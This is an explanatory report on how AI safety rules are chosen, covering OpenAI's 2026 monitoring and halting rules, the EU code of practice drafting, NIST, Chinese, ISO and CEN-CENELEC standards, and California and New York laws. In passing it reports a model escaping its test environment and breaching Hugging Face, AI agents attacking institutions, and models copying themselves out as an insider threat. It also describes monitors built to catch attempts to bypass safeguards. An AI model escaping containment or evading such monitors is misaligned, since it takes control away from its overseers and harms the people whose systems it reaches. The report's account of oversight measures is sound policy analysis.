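The August rules concentrated on monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

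In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" and was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

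By November, models and their safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

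The new rules are less clear about who makes the decisions. OpenAI writes that the advisory group and the board's safety committee "may" review and oversee its judgements at each stage, whereas the 2025 framework requires the advisory group to review every release it covers. The new wording could describe extra reviews during training, or it could give staff more discretion over when to involve the group.

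The promise to halt at the Critical level is hard to check as well. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra projects until it could move them to safer systems, but other Astra training and evaluations continued because they already met the new standards. In November it rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI can argue that its August rules were the safeguards it had promised to specify, but in that case it both wrote the standard and judged whether its own work met it.

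### The dispute over who should choose

Critics argue that because companies pay for the measures in their own frameworks, they will prefer cheap ones and remove any that become too expensive. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a related accusation when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes him describing a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Companies reply that only they know which measures are workable, and that they understood much less about the risks when they wrote their early commitments.

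The end of Anthropic's pledge fits the critics' argument best, because a pause would have been very expensive and the company removed the commitment before it had to act on it. A smaller change from May 2025 fits too. Version 2.1 had required Anthropic's next level of security to resist all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in general from that requirement. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and put that level of security into effect. The company may have learned while preparing the release that the original requirement was unrealistic, or it may have changed the requirement because it wasn't going to meet it. Anthropic called the revision minor, and its published explanation doesn't settle the question.

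OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is a weaker example for the critics. OpenAI did not mention cost, and testing for persuasion probably cost little compared with a pause in training. The removal does show how much power a company has when it defines severe harm itself.

OpenAI's new rules are evidence that companies don't choose only easy measures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. However, it acted after an embarrassing public failure. A model that escapes from its test environment also threatens OpenAI's own systems, so the company had a direct interest in fixing the problem.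 Its incentives are weaker where the harm would fall mostly on other people, as with election interference.

The same rewrite weakens the companies' argument about poor information. The examples in OpenAI's 2025 appendix already included limiting a model's internet access, having another AI supervise its actions and keeping a log that nobody can edit. OpenAI knew about these measures more than a year before the breach and had left them optional. It did learn from the incident that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone, which explains why it made the other measures stricter.

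Companies know more than outsiders about what a measure costs and how well it works on their systems. Much of that advantage comes from controlling access. METR needed only about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to question the company's judgement about its AI-research threshold. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to material such as source code, training data and unfinished models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement fell short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House and, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

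Anthropic accepts part of the critics' case. In its current policy, it writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments set up such a system.

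## How the European code of practice was drafted

Companies usually write their safety frameworks in private and publish only the finished version. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went through three published drafts before the final text, so anyone can follow a measure from one version to the next. The drafters also published reasons for some of the changes.

### What the law left open

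The EU's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024. Article 55 applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly, large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and have adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice.

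Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill in the details. The drafters had to take account of international approaches and keep the measures in proportion to the risks. The European Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would then assess whether the code was adequate. The code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply. The chairs said it could serve until European technical standards are ready.

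### Who took part and who wrote the text

The AI Office published an open call for participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the process involved AI developers, companies that build on their models, industry bodies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. A separate public consultation received 427 submissions.

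The participants joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with risk assessment, technical measures and governance, which are the subjects of the Safety and Security chapter.

Participants could comment, but 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, and for a mix of genders and countries. To count as independent, they could have no financial interests in the outcome. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report*.

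Each round followed roughly the same steps. The chairs published a draft and then met the working groups, where participants could speak, ask questions and answer polls. Participants could also send written comments. The chairs met AI companies separately, briefed the member states, and revised the text.

| Version | Published | Time for written comments | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
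| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Not stated |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The schedule slipped towards the end. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the third draft had been due in the week of 17 February. The final text came out almost ten weeks after the May deadline, which left companies 23 days before their legal duties began.

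### From 18 commitments to 12

The third draft contains 18 commitments, 16 of them on safety and security. The final code contains 12. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ten on safety and security. Much of the reduction came from reorganising the text.

| Safety commitment in the third draft | Place in the final text |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk throughout a model's life | Within the commitment on frameworks |
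| Checking that the framework is adequate | Within the commitment on frameworks |
| Independent external assessors | An appendix on model evaluations, with rules on access after release |
| No retaliation against workers who report risks | An example of a healthy risk culture |
| Notifying the AI Office | Within the commitments on frameworks and model reports |
| Documentation; public transparency (two commitments) | One combined commitment |

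The number of commitments fell from 16 to 10 because five lost their separate status and two became one. Moving a measure into a list of examples weakens it, but moving it to an appendix does not by itself, since signatories still have to follow the appendices.

### External evaluation: kept, but narrower

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the AI Act does not provide for such outside audits. The chairs therefore made a general duty more concrete by adding a measure that legislators had not specified.

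The chairs were unsure about the details and asked readers when outside assessment would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, who would count as a suitable evaluator, and how the code should allow for the industry's "current immaturity".

By the third draft, the code would require signatories to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, unless a model was safe enough to be exempt. The European think tank interface called this arguably the most contentious measure in the process and supported it despite growing industry opposition. Industry bodies called the assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, more generally criticized some provisions for going beyond the Act or requiring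 things the field wasn't ready to supply.

The final text still requires outside evaluators to test a model, but the requirement no longer extends to the rest of the company's risk assessment. A signatory that finds no qualified evaluators can go without them only if it started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office.

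The text became more precise about the evaluators' working conditions. They may not depend on the company financially, and they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

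The chairs do not appear to have published a reason for narrowing the measure. The exception for failed searches addresses the complaint that there are too few qualified evaluators. But it also gives companies an incentive to search badly, so the measure's effect depends heavily on how closely the AI Office reads their explanations.

### The list of risks: shorter, with a wider search

In the first draft, signatories had to treat six risks as systemic:

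- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The final text requires every signatory to assess four "specified" risks. It keeps weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation on this list but drops discrimination. Automated AI research is now a possible source of risk, and loss of control covers AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own.

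The dispute over discrimination and other fundamental rights peaked with the third draft. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected that the selected risks left out discrimination and privacy, although the AI Act's recitals mention both. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, said the draft had downgraded these risks to "optional". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the chairs' note that risk tiers (defined levels of risk) had become mandatory only for the selected risks.

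The chairs defended their approach in an online explainer that cited company frameworks, including Anthropic's. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups replied that the Act requires developers to address every systemic risk, even those that other organisations also have legal duties over. They argued that the shorter list could mislead developers about what the law expects of them.

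The legal argument depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants, so there is a fair case that discrimination often falls outside the definition. The reference to company frameworks is a weaker justification. Those frameworks have a narrow focus, and if drafters use them as a guide, the companies help decide, through their earlier choices, what a code tied to the law will require of them.

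Some people thought the original list already leaned too far that way. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft, warned that work on the listed categories could divert resources from risks with more recent evidence behind them.

The final text includes part of what the critics wanted. Signatories must consider a wider set of possible risks, including those to privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes, and identify any that are systemic for their model, though each company makes that judgment itself. Companies must use measurable tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for any additional risk if such tiers are unsuitable.

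The presence of manipulation on the compulsory list probably helps to explain why OpenAI brought it back in its governance framework.

### Whistleblower protection: from commitment to example

The first draft committed signatories to setting up whistleblowing channels and giving "appropriate" protection to the people who use them. The third draft made protection from retaliation a separate commitment. Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who told the AI Office or a national authority about systemic risks. They would also remind staff at least once a year of an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed.

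In the final text, non-retaliation is one of seven examples of what a healthy risk culture might look like. Others include clear communication from leaders and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A signatory must promote a healthy risk culture but could argue that it does so without meeting every example.

The example covers demotion, legal action, bad performance reviews and hostile working conditions as well as dismissal. The effect of the change is also limited because the EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act whether or not a company signs the code, as the final text acknowledges. This overlap is a plausible reason for the change, although the chairs do not appear to have given it as one. A separate commitment would still have helped in cases the directive may not cover, such as when a worker reports a serious risk that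 doesn't break any rule.

### Performance indicators: planned, tried and cut

The first draft was supposed to lead to a code with three levels. Each broad measure would have sub-measures, and key performance indicators would provide evidence that a company had carried them out. The chairs also suggested attaching indicators to if-then rules, to guide the safeguards that a capability triggers. For a severe risk, they thought several indicators per sub-measure might be appropriate.

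The second draft contained the first examples of the indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) then dropped them, and the chairs told readers not to expect them in the final version. The chairs said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and had concentrated on simplifying the code, which probably contributed to the decision.

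There was a good case for replacing the indicators with reports. A numerical target can go out of date quickly, and a company can meet it without making a model any safer. Companies can use reports to describe unexpected problems that no indicator covers. But reports are harder to compare, and the AI Office must judge each one without an agreed measure of success. The chairs explained what replaced the indicators, but not why reports would be better.

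### Security: a named level becomes a described attacker

The third draft required signatories to protect unreleased models to at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, and to aim for higher levels under conditions set out in the detailed measures.

The final text does not require a particular RAND security level. Each signatory defines its own security goal, which must cover certain attackers. One is a group with no existing access to the company and the abilities of about ten experienced professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Another is an insider, such as a disgruntled employee or an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems.

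Samwald and colleagues mention RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance. The new version is easier to understand without reading another document, and its minimum is still demanding. However, it no longer specifies the levels a company should aim for as its models improve, only that the goal must take account of current and expected capabilities. The chairs do not appear to have explained this change either.

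### What a signatory's framework must contain

A company that signs the code still writes its own safety framework, which the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. Besides a general description of how the company assesses and reduces risk, it has to contain:

- the points at which staff will run quick tests during a model's development and use, with reasons for choosing them
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do
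- the safeguards the company would need at each tier
- a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far
- an account of whether governments and other outsiders influence its decisions, and how
- a division of responsibility for managing risk, and a procedure for updating the framework

For each risk with tiers, at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Forecasts can be ranges or probabilities, and must include the assumptions behind them.

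Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable, allowing a safety margin. The margin has to account for flawed tests, safeguards that users bypass, and model abilities that improve after the assessment. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds.

This rule is stricter than the one in the first draft, which let a company set conditions for proceeding that included a cost-benefit analysis. The final text drops that option and has no express exception for competitors' behaviour like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Still, the company sets the tiers and decides what is acceptable, so it could choose lenient criteria and then follow them.

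The AI Office gets more information than the public. It receives the complete framework within five business days of the company approving it, and a report on each model by the time of release. The report must include the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The first draft required reports to arrive before the decisions they concerned. The final text allows a company acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version with its main reasons.

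Signatories must review their frameworks at least every 12 months and record any breaches of them. Each update must come with a log of what changed and why, which would help anyone trying to understand a revision like Anthropic's narrower security requirement of May 2025. However, a company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

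METR (2025) turned these requirements into an example framework for an imaginary developer and left some sections for companies to fill in. METR based the framework mainly on the code and warned that it might not fully comply.

### How far a signatory may substitute other measures

Signatories have the most freedom over technical safety measures. The code gives eight examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training a model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to vetted users first. None is compulsory, but signatories must choose measures that suit the risk and can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

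The security rules are tighter because the code pairs most objectives with a particular measure. For example, a company should filter emails for suspicious links and attachments to make it harder for attackers to trick staff. It may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice in its report to the AI Office.

The code describes a governance arrangement that counts as sufficient. It includes a board-level committee that oversees risk and an executive who monitors risk without also running research or products. A company can organise itself differently, but then it is not automatically presumed to have met the requirement.

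The code also favours substitution as a general principle. If a company can show that a more efficient method is at least as safe, others should recognise it as an advance and consider adopting it. The chairs wanted developers to compete on safety methods, which a rigid list would have discouraged. Companies must record why they chose an innovative method, and they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

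A signatory that substitutes other measures must still follow the basic procedure of assessing the four specified risks, adopting a framework and reporting to the AI Office. The difficult cases will be about what counts as showing that a substitute is equally safe. The code has no general test for this, and without performance indicators the AI Office has to decide case by case.

### Disputes over who had influence

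Critics mainly complained that participants in the process did not write the text, and that AI companies had privileged access to the people who did.

Nine people wrote the safety chapter and had to handle hundreds of written submissions in each round. Participants whose proposals were dropped may never have learned why. The chairs said the feedback had been "extremely helpful" and had led to "substantial changes", but they also admitted that they needed more time for consultation.

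1,000 people could hardly have drafted a consistent text in under a year, so a small group had to do it. The authors were also financially independent, which gives the code an advantage over frameworks that companies write for themselves. The AI Office is in a more awkward position because it appointed the authors, ran the process, helped to judge the result and now supervises the companies.

The complaint about access concerns the workshops that the chairs held for AI companies, which could also attend the ordinary meetings. The workshops began on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and continued in every round. The Commission justified them by saying that developers were the code's "main addressees". It also promised to share the minutes with all participants, according to its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

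It was reasonable to consult developers separately, because the drafters needed their knowledge of cost and feasibility. The delay in offering something similar to others is harder to justify. Only one round of drafting remained in March 2025, when the chairs announced plans, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), for extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build on the models.

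The drafts don't show how much the workshops influenced the text. Several late revisions, including those on outside assessment and whistleblowers, gave companies more leeway. But external testing stayed in despite strong industry opposition, and the final text restored some attention to fundamental rights. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, judged that the safety chapter would probably move leading companies towards safer practices.

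### Who signed, and what has happened since

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and must show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

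Meta refused to sign the code, and neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek was on the list of signatories in September 2026. Developers that don't sign must find their own way to prove that they comply. According to the Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

The safety chapter applies to fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests, because it covers only developers of models above a threshold, currently 10²⁵ calculations in training. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that between five and 15 companies worldwide meet this threshold. Many of the smaller signatories therefore have no duties under the chapter, and Meta, one of the few large developers it could have covered, refused to sign.

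The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model, or order its recall. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Five weeks after the powers began, the Commission's page on the code mentioned this taskforce but no enforcement action. The page is a general introduction that doesn't list cases, so it is poor evidence of how active the AI Office has been.

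## How agencies, standards bodies, legislatures and industry groups choose measures

The European code had 13 authors, and the public could comment on their drafts. Other bodies divide the work differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invites comments and makes the final decision itself. National delegations vote on drafts at ISO and the IEC, which publish international standards, and at their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. A California bill needs majorities in both chambers of the legislature and usually the governor's signature, while an industry group needs only its members' agreement.

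A measure needs someone to propose it, and then has to get past everyone who can block it.

| Body | Who proposes measures | Who can block them | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Staff, working-group members, commenters | The agency and the administration above it | Drafts and comments |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Officials and experts from laboratories, universities and companies | Probably the agency itself | Successive versions and a list of contributors |
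| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | Experts sent by national bodies | A large enough minority of countries | The finished standard, usually for sale |
| California legislature | Legislators and the groups that sponsor a bill | Either chamber, or the governor | Versions of the bill, analyses and votes |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably the same three companies | None announced |

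### NIST: open drafts, staff decisions

In 2020 Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked the public for ideas in July 2021, published a concept paper and two drafts, held workshops, and released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. About 240 organisations sent comments on the drafts.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. Each part lists outcomes, such as having a way to inventory AI systems, and leaves the organisation to work out how to achieve them. Both a bank and an AI developer can therefore use the framework, but it gives the developer little help in choosing between two safeguards.

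NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. It had set up a public working group in 2023, which about 2,500 people joined. The April 2024 draft suggested more than 400 actions, and the final version has just over 200. NIST does not appear to have explained why it removed each action. Some actions overlapped, so the shorter list may have lost little, but readers have to compare the two versions line by line to check.

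Commenters can't veto anything in a NIST document, but the administration in power can pressure the agency. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan selected these subjects by political priority and did not assess the measures that dealt with them. An open drafting process does not protect measures from such instructions. NIST has continued to add companion documents. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity and invited comments into the new year.

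### China: one regulator and many contributors

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is also non-binding guidance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the project. Two bodies under it released the document: TC260, which writes many of China's technical AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. The contributors included leading research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

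The drafters organised the framework around nearly thirty risks and paired specific risks with technical countermeasures. This improves on the documents in which Saeri and colleagues found no such links. Pairing also shows which risks nobody has a good answer to. For example, a flaw in an open-source model, which anyone can download and adapt, can spread to the products people build on it. The framework's countermeasure is that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

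The framework's more concrete entries call for developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from a model's training, so that terrorists can't learn about weapons from it. The framework also suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations to guard against loss of control.

The drafters of China's framework revised it after only a year, and version 2.0 has much more on open-source models, jobs and catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would with NIST's framework. The regulator that guides the framework's list of measures also has power over the companies, so there are fewer points at which someone could stop a measure.

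The list of contributors doesn't show who proposed or objected to each measure. It is also unclear how the Communist Party ranks the risks. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, so a measure against losing control of a model could stay listed for years without a regulator enforcing it.

### ISO and the IEC: a vote of countries

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and each participating country has one vote. A new project needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and a few of them must commit experts to the work. Those experts write the drafts and deal with comments from the national bodies.

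The full draft then goes to a vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. If 32 participating members vote and nobody else does, nine votes against (28%) are enough to block the draft, even if the other 23 members (72%) vote in favour.

ISO aims for consensus well before a draft standard goes to a vote, and defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Drafters therefore have a reason to make a disputed measure more general or optional. This can produce a standard about procedure, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and choose controls. An annex lists possible controls, and the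 organisation can leave some out if it explains why. An auditor can confirm that a company met these requirements without learning whether its models are safe.

Neither organisation pays the experts, so their employers have to cover their time and travel, often for several years. A large technology company can send staff to the committees of several countries at once, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to one. The public sees little of the discussion, because drafts and comments mostly circulate within the committees.

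### CEN-CENELEC and the late European standards

CEN and CENELEC run a similar process through a joint AI committee, JTC 21, but they give larger countries more weight in the main votes. The EU funds some organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests so that they can attend. These organisations can argue for a measure but cannot vote on it.

These standards have a legal role that ISO's usually lack. If the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for such standards in 2023. They mainly cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so they will not directly replace the code of practice for general-purpose models.

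The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional steps to speed up the most delayed drafts. A small group of experts would finish them, and a draft that passed the public enquiry stage could be published without a separate final vote. Skipping that vote saves months, but national bodies can then no longer reject a measure after seeing how the drafters dealt with their comments. The two organizations aimed to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A standard on quality management was the first to reach the enquiry stage.

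### SB 53: fixed subjects, open measures

California's legislature first tried to require particular measures. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut their models down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, but he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and he convened experts to advise on them.

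SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, draws on that group's report. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Instead, each large developer had to publish a document covering a fixed set of subjects, including:

- how it tests for catastrophic risks
- which measures it uses to reduce them, and how it checks that they work
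- how far it uses third parties to assess the risks and the measures
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it would respond to a serious incident
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models

A developer could cover the third subject by stating that it used no third parties, as it could under the Seoul commitments. The final law keeps this approach and also penalises a company for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises rather than precise ones, although a company that writes too little risks embarrassment when readers compare its framework with a competitor's.

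Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the approach as a way to act before the evidence is complete. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to check their claims. This should produce better evidence for later laws. The approach works only if government bodies actually check the claims, and SB 53 began with little checking.

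### How the bill changed on its way through

It is much easier to trace how a bill was drafted than how a standard was. The committee's analysis of SB 53 names the bill's sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and its opponents, who included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The analysis also lists the committee's amendments and gives reasons for several of them.

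One amendment would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The committee delayed this requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later noted that legislators had changed the bill "to address opposition concerns". That probably explains why they dropped the audits, which were among the most demanding provisions in the July text.

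SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the committee's July amendments to SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could. A later change was less favourable to the companies. The July draft counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50. The alternative test, $1 billion in damage, stayed the same. OpenAI used similar figures in its governance framework eight months later, so the legislators' threshold now influences what the company counts as severe.

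The California law also requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that ignores NIST or ISO standards therefore has to explain that choice publicly. The phrase about industry consensus also gives companies a reason to write standards together, because they could then cite them in their frameworks.

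### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most advanced models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, they will have to register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and issue transparency reports on their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

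New York has added two bodies that could examine the measures themselves. A new state office will oversee the developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review their frameworks and will test models independently. A possible weakness, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, is that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. That would exclude unreleased models, including the kind that breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

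Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of compliance. California's legislators considered a similar requirement but dropped it, though a company that operates in both states will still have to meet the Illinois one.

### California proposes minimum standards

Newsom moved closer to SB 1047's approach in autumn 2026, after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies. He asked for stronger safety rules in a September executive order, and California's Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

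The report's main change is that the state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards, which every large developer would have to meet during training and development as well as after release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations: developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could limit that use.

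The recommendations leave most of the standards for later. These would draw on national and international standards, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed independent evaluators would turn them into test procedures. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* notes that the report also refers approvingly to draft standards from Guidelight AI Standards. The state would have the authority to choose, but much of the wording could come from existing documents, including some written outside government. California's requirements would then reflect NIST and ISO standards and the compromises behind them.

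Evaluators would have a lot of power under this plan, because their tests can make a vague standard strict or lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers. It also recommends that the state license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. These measures are sensible, but there are still too few qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth.

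Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and supports the plan, likes that companies would have to prove they comply. If they couldn't, a court could stop them from developing models further until they did. Some other supporters have a more direct interest in the plan. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports praise from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party auditing, a field that would grow quickly if the plan became law. AVERI may be right about audits, but its interest makes its praise weak evidence of how well they work.

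The report covers only catastrophic risk. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children, though it argues that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. CEN-CENELEC's committee has almost the opposite priorities, because the "high-risk" uses in the AI Act include decisions about jobs, education and credit.

### What could still be lost

None of the recommendations is law, and legislators can drop any of them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January 2027 and has promised to act quickly. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap on AI systems that do AI research. A bill from Becerra's allies might therefore leave out the cap, the report's most unusual measure, even if no one argued against it.

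The timetable also affects how strong the law can be. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Making it take effect immediately would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which would give a minority more power to weaken it. In a special session, a simple majority could pass a law that would take effect about three months after the session ended.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

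Companies can also propose the laws that would apply to them. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, based on a framework it published in June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers that fall under the bill would have to check what serious risks their models pose and make their safety plans and reports public. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and tell the Department of Commerce about major incidents. The June framework would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

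| Question | SB 53 | California report | Anthropic's draft bill |
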